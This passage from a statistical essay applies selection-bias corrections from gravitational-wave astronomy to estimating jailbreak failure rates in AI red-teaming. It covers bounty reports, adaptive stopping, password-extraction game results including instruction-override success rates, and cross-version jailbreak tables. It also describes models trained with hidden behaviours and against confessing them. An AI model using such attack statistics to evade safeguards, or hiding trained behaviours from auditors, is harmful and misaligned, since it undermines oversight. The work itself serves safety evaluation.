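In the example, a medium reading is twice as probable from a bright source (20%) as from a faint one (10%). Multiplying these probabilities by the detection chances, 0.9 for bright sources and 0.1 for faint ones, makes the reading appear 18 times as probable from a bright source. The estimated share of bright sources then rises from 50% to 100%, even if A is still in the denominator.

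Loredo made this mistake in an early analysis of neutrinos from a supernova, and later found it in another group's study of small bodies beyond Neptune. More data does not correct it. In Loredo's simulations, surveys of 100 objects sometimes gave nearly correct answers by chance, but surveys of 1,000 converged on the wrong answer. Mandel and colleagues tested a version of the mistake that also leaves out A. The bias was smaller than the statistical error with 10 simulated events but obvious with 100. A red team with ten failures could misjudge its selection function just as badly and see no sign of it in the results.

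### Measuring what a search can find

The correction requires p_det(θ), which physicists measure by adding simulated signals, called injections, to real detector data. They run their usual search on the combined data and count how many injections it finds.

*Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (Essick, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIGO in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, which detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes and neutron stars produce. For observations from May 2023 to January 2024, the team generated 433,157,717 simulated signals and injected 3,974,400 of them. The searches recovered 476,415, using a threshold that noise alone would pass about once a year. The team spread the injections over the whole period, so the results also reflect changes in the detectors. For instance,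 the detectors run more reliably at some times of day, which makes some parts of the sky easier to observe.

Physicists can reuse one set of injections for many possible populations by reweighting it. Suppose they inject 500 bright and 500 faint signals and recover 450 of the bright ones and 50 of the faint ones. To find the detectable share of a population that is 80% bright, they count each recovered bright signal 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each recovered faint one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The weighted total is 740, and dividing by the 1,000 injections gives 74%.

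Reweighting fails if the population contains sources unlike any of the injections. The formula still returns a number, but it leaves out those sources, a problem that Essick and colleagues call a "silent truncation error". In *Hierarchical Population Inference with Normalizing Flows for Binary Black Holes*, Iampieri and Mastrogiovanni (2026) therefore make claims about the population only where injections support them. They caution that this restriction can make mass and distance appear linked when they are not, and they test for this effect.

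### A census of 267 mergers

In *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the teams behind the three detectors applied this likelihood to 267 candidate mergers, about ten of which they expect to be noise. They measured what the searches could find using about 1.21 million recovered injections from the third and fourth observing runs and a separate set for the first two. Their 90% interval for the merger rate of black hole pairs is 27.5 to 49.4 per year in each cubic gigaparsec (a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on a side). This is the rate roughly 2.5 billion years ago, where the data constrain it best.

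Selection matters a lot here because heavier pairs produce stronger signals. Mandel and colleagues note that for light pairs, doubling the masses multiplies the volume a search can cover by about 5.7. After the correction, the larger black hole has 8 to 15 times the Sun's mass in 60% to 72% of mergers, depending on the model.

One of the models in *GWTC-5.0* divides the possible pairs of masses into 10,000 cells and gives each cell its own merger rate. With fewer than 270 mergers, almost all the cells are empty, so the model pulls the logarithm of each cell's rate toward those of the neighbouring cells and estimates from the data how strongly to pull. This is partial pooling toward neighbours instead of a common mean. Masses have a natural order that determines which cells are neighbours, but a red team would have to decide which jailbreak categories are close to one another.

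The teams also leave out some good data. They exclude a test period before the main run to avoid "potential human-selection bias", even though it contained one merger that met the threshold. They also exclude mergers that outside groups found in the same recordings, because the correction requires a consistent account of how every event entered the catalogue.

### Whether the premises hold for red teaming

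The method assumes that the sources exist independently of the observer and do not react to being observed. It also assumes that detection follows a known rule applied to the data, and that physicists can measure how well that rule performs. Red-team data meet some of these assumptions better than others.

Black holes merge at the same rate whether or not anyone detects them. Similarly, a fixed model version has a definite chance of failing on a given prompt at given settings. But nothing in nature determines how common each prompt is. Physicists can count mergers per year in a volume of space, while a red team has to choose a distribution of attacks before "the failure rate" means anything. Software testers have a related difficulty. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that an estimated number of faults does not show how reliable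 a program is for its users without a profile of how they use it, which is notoriously hard to obtain.

Detecting a merger does not change it, and finding a failure does not change a model version unless the developer patches it. But testers react to what they find, which affects which attempts they make next.

The premise about the detection rule is the easiest to satisfy, because a judge that applies a fixed threshold to each transcript resembles a search program that applies one to detector data. Which transcripts are recorded matters more, and logs and bounty reports differ sharply in this respect.

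### Logged attempts and bounty reports

If a red team logs every attempt, successful or not, each attempt enters the data with probability 1. The detectable share A is then also 1, and the likelihood with selection reduces to the ordinary binomial likelihood. The team therefore has an advantage over the astronomers, because it doesn't have to estimate how many attempts it failed to see. It loses this advantage if testers log only the attempts they find interesting.

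In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report successful attacks. The reports record successes but not the total number of attempts. Suppose the average failure rate is m and participants report a share r of their successes. The probability that an attempt produces a report is then r × m. To correct for the missing attempts, the likelihood divides this probability by the share of attempts that enter the data, which is also r × m. Each report therefore contributes a factor of 1, whatever the value of m. A report's content shows that a weakness exists, but reports alone can't be used to estimate how often attempts succeed.

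The company cannot tell how often a technique works from the number of reports unless it also knows how many attempts people made. Suppose hunters report every success and submit 30 role-play reports and 10 encoding reports. If they made 3,000 role-play attempts and 1,000 encoding attempts, both techniques worked 1% of the time. If they made 6,000 and 500, role-play worked 0.5% of the time and encoding 2%. A hierarchical model cannot fix this because the report counts it pools depend on effort and willingness to report as well as on the failure rate.

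Astronomers have had to set aside data for the same reason. When Loredo wrote, they knew of nearly 1,000 bodies beyond Neptune, but only about 100 came from surveys whose coverage and sensitivity were documented well enough for a rigorous population analysis. Loredo adds that even surveys that found nothing are useful, because they limit how common such bodies can be. Bounty programmes lack the equivalent data because hunters don't report failed attempts.

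Outside information can partly correct selection bias. Astuti (2022), in *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction*, corrects samples of social media users, who are not typical of the public. The method requires the average of the quantity of interest in the whole population and each group's chance of entering the sample, both from an independent source. In 2,000 simulated cases, treating the sample as if it were the population put 19% of people in the wrong place in the distribution, and the correction reduced this to about 13%. For a bounty programme, the independent source might be a record of the hunters' sessions with the model, including the unsuccessful ones, which would in effect turn the programme into a logged test.

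Duplicate reports can also suggest how many weaknesses remain unseen. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies a method that ecologists use to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. If two independent groups of testers find 20 and 15 bugs, with 10 in common, the second group found half of the first group's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs. Since it found 15, the estimated total is 30. In the paper's example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, and the estimated total is 24. The paper uses several versions of the method, some of which allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them. To use the method for red-teaming, a company must keep duplicate reports and be able to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. The method does not give the failure rate per attempt.

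### Planting weaknesses

A developer could imitate injections by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the model and checking how many the red team finds. Software engineers tried this in the 1970s and called it error seeding. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes the estimator, which Harlan Mills introduced. Suppose engineers plant 20 errors in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 6 original errors. Their detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, so the program probably had 6/0.75 = 8 original errors, two of which the testers missed.

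This is the same calculation as for the bright sources, and it assumes that planted and original errors are equally easy to find, which is often not true. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people tend to plant simple errors, which may explain why seeding has worked for estimating easy errors and failed for difficult ones.

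*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case. Eight fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes, ran for more than 80 years of computing time in total. In three of the target programs, they found 155 of 204 planted bugs and none of the 50 known, naturally occurring ones. Mills's estimator would have put the detection rate at 76% and the number of natural bugs at zero. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs lay close to the code the fuzzers ran most often, while the natural ones lay further away.

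The closest work in AI is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, into 56 language models and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviour in each. The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in, though these behaviours are not jailbreaks. When the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had simpler training against confessing, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged over its tools. When they learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time. A red team that had found ten natural weaknesses would estimate a total of about 20 using the first detection rate and 45 using the second.

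These results don't show which figure is closer to the detection rate for natural weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in other ways. If so, both rates are too high and both totals too low. Physicists avoid this problem because they can use the theory of gravity to make injections that closely resemble real merger signals, but red teams have no comparable theory for predicting what an undiscovered jailbreak looks like.

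Planted weaknesses are still useful for the more modest purpose of judging testers and tools. If a team misses most of the easy ones, a clean report from that team offers little reassurance. A developer can also compare testers or tools by giving them the same planted set. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool.

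### Astronomers also choose where to look

Astronomers choose where to look, much as red-teamers choose their attacks. Some of the surveys that Loredo describes covered a wide strip of sky with short exposures, which suits bright objects. Others pointed at a tiny patch for a long time to catch faint ones. Loredo can combine the surveys by multiplying their likelihoods, because astronomers report the area each survey searched and its chance of detecting an object of each brightness. A red team can similarly make 200 role-play attempts and 25 prompt injection attempts without biasing either failure rate, as long as it records both totals.

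Correction becomes difficult when the choice of what to observe depends on information that the statistical model lacks. Astronomers sometimes use one survey to pick targets for another, such as galaxy clusters found in an earlier X-ray survey. Mandel and colleagues note that the likelihood can handle this if it covers the data from both surveys and averages over any measurements that the analyst no longer has. In red-teaming, the earlier survey corresponds to whatever the testers had seen when they chose each attack, including the AI model's previous replies and tips from colleagues. A log of only prompts and verdicts omits some of this information.

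## How testers' choices change what the counts mean

Red-teamers rarely follow a fixed plan. They spend more attempts on techniques that seem to work, stop once they break the model or lose hope of doing so, and report the results that stand out. Each of these choices can move the observed proportion away from the true failure rate, even with a perfect judge and an unchanging model. Red-team selection is harder to measure than selection in an astronomical survey because it depends partly on the testers' private judgment. A Bayesian analysis can omit these choices and still be correct if the choices depended only on data included in the analysis.

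### Three kinds of adaptive choice

Statisticians study such choices with a model called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each arm is an option with an unknown average payoff, and the experimenter decides which to sample next. For a red team, an arm is a jailbreak category and a payoff is a failure of the AI model. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three decisions that can depend on earlier results: what to sample next, when to stop, and which arm to report. They call a rule optimistic if a higher payoff from an arm makes the experimenter sample it more, stop sooner or report it. Optimistic sampling biases the observed average downward, while optimistic stopping and optimistic choice of which arm to report bias it upward.

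The table shows how large these biases can be when every category has a true failure rate of 2%. Each figure is an average over many repetitions of the same exercise.

| Decision | Rule | Average observed proportion | Average estimate with Beta(2, 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 attempts, fixed in advance | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| What to test next | 25 attempts, then 75 more only if the model failed at least once | 1.1% | 1.9% |
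| When to stop | Continue until the first failure | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| What to report | 50 attempts in each of six categories, reporting only the highest | 4.7% | 2.9% |

The pooled estimates in the last column hold up well, partly because the mean of Beta(2, 98) happens to equal the true rate.

The second row is biased downward because further testing corrects only the early proportions that are too high. About 60% of the time, the first 25 attempts produce no failures, the team moves on, and the observed proportion stays at zero. When the early proportion is too high, 75 further attempts bring it back toward 2%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that this bias occurs under two conditions. The first is that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen. The second is that, when an option is passed over, its results don't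 affect which of the others gets the next sample.

The size of the bias depends on how often early results change the plan. In Nie and colleagues' smallest example, an experimenter tries two options once each, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If the options succeed at rates a and b, the bias in the first option's observed success rate is −½a(1 − a)b. When both true rates are 50%, the observed rate averages 43.75%. When both are 2%, it averages 1.98%, because both options almost always fail their first trial, so the third trial goes to the first option.

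Nie and colleagues' result applies when the option and the time of examining it are both fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues call the title of that paper misleading for practitioners, who usually look at the options that did best when the experiment ended. When sampling, stopping and choosing are all adaptive, the net bias can go either way. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best option, Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average is always biased upward, even though the algorithm favours promising options as it samples. A red team that hunts for the weakest category and then publishes that category's observed failure rate is doing something similar, so the published rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

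One formula covers both sampling and stopping. For an option chosen in advance, the bias of its observed average is:

bias = −Cov(observed average, number of samples) / expected number of samples

When testers follow up on failures, high failure proportions occur with many attempts, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. When they stop at a failure, high proportions occur with few attempts, so both signs reverse.

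A comparison between two models can have both biases at once. Suppose a team alternates between two model versions and stops as soon as the first looks clearly worse. Shin and colleagues show that this rule makes the first version's average too high and the second's too low, so the team overestimates the gap.

### Testing until the first failure

The 8% in the table comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is θ, the first failure comes on attempt n with probability (1 − θ)^(n − 1)θ. The observed proportion is then 1/n. Averaging over all possible values of n gives:

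average observed proportion = θ ln(1/θ) / (1 − θ)

At θ = 0.02 this average is 0.0798. A quarter of it comes from the 2% of runs in which the first attempt succeeds, giving an observed proportion of 100%.

This stopping rule also makes confidence intervals less reliable. The Wilson interval performs well for a fixed number of attempts, but here it excludes the true failure rate of 2% whenever the first failure comes within eight attempts, so its coverage is about 85% instead of 95%.

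Adding up the counts from many runs removes the bias that comes from stopping at a failure, but averaging the runs' proportions does not. Shin and colleagues prove that the expected number of failures always equals the true rate times the expected number of attempts. For example, at a 2% failure rate, a run that stops at the first failure takes 50 attempts on average, and one failure in 50 attempts is 2%. Total failures divided by total attempts therefore approaches the true rate as runs accumulate, as long as every run has the same true rate.

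### Why a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

If a team plans n attempts and sees one failure, the likelihood is nθ(1 − θ)^(n − 1). If it instead stops at the first failure, which happens on attempt n, the likelihood is θ(1 − θ)^(n − 1). The two differ only by the factor n, which does not depend on θ and cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a Beta(2, 98) prior, the posterior mean is 3/(100 + n) in both cases.

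The stopping rule changes which results turn up, and this affects the 8% because it is an average over possible runs with the true rate held at 2%. The posterior mean is instead an average over the true rates that could have produced the observed run. If a team drew many categories from Beta(2, 98) and tested each until the first failure, those that failed on the second attempt would have an average true rate of 3/102, or about 2.9%. Some would be safe categories that happened to fail early, and others would be weak ones.

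*Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) gives general conditions for leaving the data-collection process out of an analysis. The attempts that a team could have made but did not are missing data. A Bayesian can ignore the reasons they are missing if two conditions hold. First, given the observed data, whether an attempt is missing must not depend on the result it would have had. Second, the parameters that govern the testers' choices must be distinct from the failure rates and independent of them in the prior. Data collection that meets both conditions is called ignorable. Methods based on repeated sampling, such as the Wilson interval, need a further condition, so stopping early can make the interval unreliable while the posterior remains valid.

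The argument depends on the prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), de Heide and Grünwald respond to psychologists who had recommended stopping data collection whenever the results look convincing. They study Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and find that protection against optional stopping can fail when researchers use default or pragmatic priors instead of ones they believe. Depending on the type of prior, optional stopping ranges from no problem to a serious one.

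The testers' rule for when to stop can also bias red-team estimates. With a uniform prior, 50 planned attempts and a true failure rate of 2%, the posterior mean averages 3.8%. If the team stops at the first failure, the posterior mean averages 10.4%, which is further from the true rate than the average raw proportion. The posterior is right only for someone whose beliefs before testing match the uniform prior.

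When the stopping rule is ignorable, an analyst can still estimate the population from the marginal likelihood of all the counts, but not with shortcuts that average the observed proportions. If every category has a true failure rate of 2% and the team tests each until its first failure, the plain average tends toward 8%. Weighting each proportion by n/(n + M), with a prior strength M of 100, lowers the average to 2.6%, which is still too high.

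### Three conditions that red teaming breaks

When modeling a table of red-team counts, analysts can safely ignore the testers' choices if the log contains every attempt, the choices depend only on what is in the log, and all attempts in a cell share one failure rate. The last condition concerns the binomial model rather than the choices, but testers who learn as they go still violate it.

Unlogged attempts are the simplest problem. A tester may try ideas informally and start recording when one looks promising. If half of the unsuccessful attempts go unrecorded, a true rate of 2% appears as 3.9%. Whole techniques can also be missing from the data. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released a large set of attacks on models from Anthropic, an AI developer. They had also attacked the models informally among themselves and found successful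 role-play attacks of a kind missing from the released data. Failure counts by category from those data would therefore provide no evidence about that weakness.

Testers' private expertise violates the second condition. An experienced tester may choose a technique because it worked last month on a similar model, but the log will record only the choice. A tester will also probably persist after a hesitant refusal and give up after a flat one. If the log records both refusals as "no failure", the decision to continue depends on information that the analysis lacks. Saving full transcripts solves this only if the analyst includes the relevant features in the model.

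The third condition fails when attacks improve during a session. Suppose a tester's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth, and that the session ends at the first success. If the team limits sessions to five attempts, total successes divided by total attempts will be about 3%. With a limit of ten, it will be about 5%. The tester and model are the same in both cases, so a failure rate for the category is meaningful only if the session limit is reported with it.

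Testers also apply what they learn in one cell to others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes human testers as lifelong learners who carry any new exploit from one harmful goal to the next. A failure found in one category can therefore raise the later success rate in several others. In a model with a separate, constant rate for each category, this increase would wrongly count as evidence that the categories are alike.

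### When the number of attempts carries information

Shrinkage is especially vulnerable to these problems because it weights each proportion by its number of attempts. That is reasonable if the number of attempts is unrelated to the failure rate, or related only through logged results. But the estimates can be badly wrong if testers made few attempts because of something they knew but did not log.

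Biostatisticians call this informative cluster size. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) defines a group's size as informative if knowing it changes the expected outcome for the group's members, given the other variables in the model. In red-team data, each group is a category, and its size is the number of attempts in that category.

Two invented categories each have few attempts. In one, a tester made the model fail on the second try and moved on, and in the other, a tester gave up after five flat refusals. The table compares them with the role-play category from the main example. The last column uses the earlier mixture of Beta(2, 98) and Beta(1, 9), with equal prior weights.

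| Category | Failures / attempts | Beta(2, 98) estimate | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken on the second try | 1/2 | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Abandoned after five refusals | 0/5 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Role-play | 3/200 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

With ordinary pooling, the first two estimates are only one percentage point apart. That small gap would be right if luck alone separated the two categories, but if the first tester had picked a technique already known to work, 2.9% could be far too low. The estimate for the abandoned category could be too high. It is higher than role-play's, although the tester may have stopped because the attack looked hopeless.

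The mixture prior responds much more to the early break, but it also raises the estimate for the abandoned category, because five clean attempts are little evidence against a high rate. The counts don't include the testers' reasons for stopping, so neither prior can account for them.

Simpler summaries are less accurate. Suppose one category has a failure rate of 10% and another 1%, for a true average of 5.5%, and the team tests each until the first failure. The runs take 10 and 100 attempts on average, so combining the counts gives roughly 2/110, or 1.8%, which leans toward the safer category, as with the ten pumps. Averaging the two observed proportions tends to give about 15%, because stopping at the first failure exaggerates both rates on average.

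Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, measures how much shrinkage can hurt in a different field when the precision of an estimate is related to the true value. The Opportunity Atlas estimates how well children from poor families do as adults, for each small area of the United States. Areas with few poor families have noisy estimates and tend to offer better prospects. Ordinary shrinkage pulls these noisy estimates hardest toward the overall mean, which is too low for them. For a few of the measures Chen examined, selecting areas by their shrunken estimates worked worse than selecting them by the raw ones. For the measure used in a real housing study, the effect was milder and shrinkage still helped.

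To correct this, Chen lets the population's mean and spread depend on each estimate's precision, so a noisy estimate shrinks toward the average of other noisy ones. In simulations based on 15 measures from the atlas, this method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures.

A red team could let the expected failure rate depend on the number of attempts in the same way, but three problems limit how well this would work. Categories with few attempts include both those that testers broke quickly and those they abandoned quickly, so their average describes neither group. Six categories are also too few to estimate such a relationship. A more basic problem is that Chen assumes each estimate is centred on the true value once its precision is known. That can hold if testers set the number of attempts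 in advance, even if they used private knowledge to choose it, but not if they stop at the first failure, because the observed proportion is then always 1/n and the number of attempts is the result.

Medical trials that randomise whole groups, such as clinics, face the same difficulty. Blette and Kahan (2025) report in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* that mixed-effects models, which partially pool the groups, are biased when outcomes or treatment effects depend on group size, whether the aim is an average over people or over groups. When neither depends on size, the same models can be unbiased and noticeably more precise than the alternatives. They therefore develop tests for whether size matters. With a handful of categories and ten failures, such a test would seldom detect even a strong relationship, so a red team would do better to ask its testers why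 they stopped.

### What studies of testers show

For the oldest large data set, Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022. About 80% of the attacks came from about 15% of the participants, roughly 50 people, and some testers were much more effective than others. The models they attacked are long obsolete, but any log that many people share could be similarly uneven.

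This concentration makes the data less informative than the same number of independent attacks would be. Suppose each of the prolific testers made about 620 attacks and everyone else about 28, and that results from the same tester had a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for clustered data would then reduce the 38,961 attacks to the equivalent of fewer than 800 independent ones. The correlation is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Payment may have made the problem worse, because most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, and some reused one template repeatedly to finish faster.

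Ganguli and colleagues assigned testers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking, so skilled testers could not choose to focus on one model. They also reanalyzed their results with a separate effect for each tester and adjustments for the harmfulness of the stated aim and the recruitment platform, and the main differences between models remained. These steps make comparisons between models more reliable, but not comparisons between attack techniques, because testers chose their own techniques.

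In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for that choice. Gandalf is an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Over five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. A session was one player's time on one level, and it ended when the player entered the right password or gave up. The game randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks for the model, such as open conversation or summarising a text. It also randomised the order of the three middle levels, each with a different defence.

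Players chose their own techniques and adapted them to the defence they faced, which makes simple success rates misleading. In an invented example, technique A works in 40 of 80 attempts against a weak defence and 1 of 20 against a strong one, while technique B works in 12 of 20 and 8 of 80, respectively. B has the higher success rate against both the weak defence (60% to 50%) and the strong one (10% to 5%), but A has the higher rate overall (41% to 20%) because players mostly used B against the strong defence.

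Pfister and colleagues correct for this by calculating each technique's success rate separately for every combination of defence and model, then averaging the results with the same weights for all techniques. In the example, equal weights give 27.5% for A and 35% for B. In the real data, attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions had an adjusted success rate of about 50% when the model's task was to summarise and about 20% in open conversation.

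The adjustment removes the effect of the defence, but it assumes that nothing else influences both the technique and the outcome. Skilled players may well use different techniques from beginners, and the analysis does not adjust for skill. The analysis also uses only the last prompt of each session, which discards about 87% of prompts because sessions averaged 7.7 prompts. The discarded prompts include nearly all the failed attempts that came before a success. The results are therefore closer to success rates per session than per attempt, and techniques that players tried and dropped are rarely counted.

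Gandalf also shows how selection builds up over a sequence of tests. Only players who had beaten all the earlier levels reached the last one, which combined the defences. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of them beat it, depending on the model's task. An average player would presumably have done worse, so these rates apply to the most successful and persistent players.

The attacker's ability also matters when the attacker is an AI model. Panfilov and colleagues ran four automated attack methods on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using 50 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score.

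For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap, which is the log-odds of the attacker's test score minus the log-odds of the target's. The median curve across most targets is:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If attacker and target both score 62%, the curve predicts success on 31% of requests. If the target scores 82% instead, it predicts about 7%, and if the attacker scores 82% and the target 62%, about 73%. These rates are for the best of up to 25 tries per request, so they are not comparable with a failure rate per attempt. Four early Llama models did not fit the curve and were much harder to break than their scores implied, probably because of unusually heavy safety training.

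The study still undermines the idea that a category has a single failure rate. If a developer releases a more capable model and tests it with the same attackers, the attackers' success rate may fall from 31% to 7% without any improvement in safety training. An attacker as capable as the new model would raise it back to 31%. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the attackers, and pooling results from weak and strong testers gives an average over the testers who took part.

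### What a red team can do about it

The easiest remedy is to add tester effects to the model. In the log-odds model, each tester gets a deviation alongside the category's, and the analyst partially pools both. If the testers' effects have a standard deviation of 1, a tester one standard deviation above average raises a 2% failure rate to 5.3%, and a tester one standard deviation below average lowers it to 0.7%. The model can separate tester effects from category effects only if testers overlap across categories. If one expert makes all the multi-turn attempts, the analyst cannot tell whether the technique or the expert was responsible. A single effect per tester also fails to capture someone who is brilliant at one technique and mediocre at the rest.

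Full logs address the other main gap. A useful log records every attempt, including informal ones, along with the order of attempts, the planned number and the reason for stopping. Five attempts in a category mean something very different depending on whether the tester stopped because they broke the model, ran out of time or thought the category looked hopeless. Testers will not write down every hunch, so logging makes ignorability more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

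Software can go further by making some of the choices itself and recording the probability of each. An analyst can then weight each result by one divided by the probability that the program would choose that category at that moment. This corrects the bias from adaptive sampling without assuming anything about the population of rates, as long as no category's probability falls to zero. However, the weights make the estimates noisier. A failure found when its category had a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection counts as 100 failures, which would add 20 percentage points to that category's estimate in a series of 500 attempts. For rare failures, the weights are therefore more useful for checking the hierarchical model than for replacing it.

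Nie and colleagues test two other corrections. The first is a conditional maximum-likelihood method, which estimates the rates while accounting for how earlier results led to the choices made. It reduced both bias and error in their experiments, but it requires a selection rule that the analyst can write down, which human testers seldom have. The second is to hold out data that played no part in the choices. A red team can do this for its headline result with few extra attempts. If it picks the worst of six categories after 50 attempts in each, it can run 50 new attempts on that category and report only those. In the earlier example, this would lower the average reported rate from 4.7% to the true 2%.

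The most general safeguard is to assign a share of the attempts at random. Before testing starts, the team randomly draws the category, prompt and tester for each of these attempts, then runs all of them whatever happens. Testers can use the remaining attempts to hunt for failures, which is usually the main purpose of the exercise. The random attempts should use fresh conversations and prompts written in advance, so that nothing testers learn while hunting for failures affects them.

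A randomised fifth of 500 attempts would give about 17 per category. With no failures in 17, the 95% upper bound on a category's rate is still 16%, so the random share cannot replace pooling. It can help estimate the common rate without the influence of the testers' choices and show how much those choices matter. Even this takes a fair number of attempts. Suppose the testers find 24 failures in 400 freely chosen attempts (6%) and 2 in the 100 random ones (2%). If the true rate were 6% in both parts, two or fewer failures in the random part would still occur about 6% of the time. The team would have good reason to suspect, but could not be sure, that the freely chosen attempts overstate the rate for its chosen mix of prompts.

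Random assignment also spreads testers across categories, which allows the model to separate tester effects from category effects. It does not change who the testers are, so a random share run by beginners would give an unbiased estimate only of how often beginners succeed.

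## Borrowing evidence from earlier model versions

A red team testing a new model version usually has results from the previous one, often far more than it can collect before release. These results seem worth using because they come from the same kinds of attack on a similar system. But the developer has since changed the system, perhaps to fix the very failures that were counted, so a statistical model that uses the old results has to allow for how much one version can differ from the next.

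### A table of categories by versions

The log-odds model extends to a table with a row for each category and a column for each version. If θ is the failure rate in one cell, then:

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = μ + category effect + version effect + interaction

Here μ is the common level. The category effect measures how well a technique works across versions and is estimated from the whole row. The version effect measures how easily a version fails across techniques and is estimated from the whole column. The interaction covers anything specific to one cell, such as a patch against role-play in the latest version. Each set of effects has its own population, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that the analyst estimates or assumes. The estimate for a cell with few attempts shrinks toward the value predicted by its row and column.

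Interactions are hard to estimate from sparse tables. When failures are rare, the standard error of a log-odds estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures. An interaction compares four cells (two categories on two versions). With four failures in each cell, its standard error is about 1, so the 95% interval for the ratio of odds ratios runs from about one-seventh of the estimate to seven times the estimate. Category and version effects are easier to estimate because whole rows and columns contain more failures. The amount of variation between versions is still hard to estimate, because two versions give only one difference to estimate it from.

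Larger counts show that interactions can be too big to ignore. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, reads the replies and builds on the most promising ones. A persuasion attack rewrites the request once, without feedback. Fixed disguises include encodings and stock role-play templates.

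| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667/7,826 (8.5%) | 393/7,826 (5.0%) | 685/7,826 (8.8%) |
| Persuasion | 235/7,826 (3.0%) | 33/7,826 (0.4%) | 597/7,826 (7.6%) |
| Fixed disguises | 80/46,956 (0.17%) | 17/46,956 (0.04%) | Not tested |

If attack method and model version did not interact, the ratio of the odds of success for persuasion to those for tree search would be the same on every version. The actual ratios are 0.33, 0.08 and 0.86. An analyst who had only the tree-search result for Fable 5.1 and used the ratio from Fable 5 would have predicted a persuasion rate of 0.8%, a tenth of the true figure. A small red team could easily have missed the change, because its expected counts would be compatible with no interaction. With 50 attempts per cell, it would expect two or three failures for tree search on Fable 5, probably none for persuasion, and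 about four for each on Fable 5.1.

The fractions imply an interaction standard deviation of about 0.8, but this estimate is rough because it comes from only two kinds of attack on three versions. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 for most levels of their examples, and that prior would practically rule out a value this large.

Part of the jump may come from the newer attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that the new attacker cannot explain the whole jump, since a stronger attacker should raise success rates for all attacks, yet tree-search success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The version effect also reflects how often each model replies. Fable 5 replied to 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among tree-search attempts that drew a reply, the success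 rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. For persuasion, the corresponding rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, so reply rates do not explain the difference there.

### The nearest fitted models

Franco compares the rates directly, without pooling. Ford and colleagues come closest to fitting the category-by-version model. They reused the attack scenarios that Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had tried on an earlier generation of the same four model families. Both studies fitted models with an effect for each prompt and each rater, but each analysed its own generation separately. Ford and colleagues compare the generations only through raw success rates:

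| Model family | Earlier generation (English) | Later generation (English) | Later generation (English and Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT | 19.2% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 50.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 31.2% | 33.4% |

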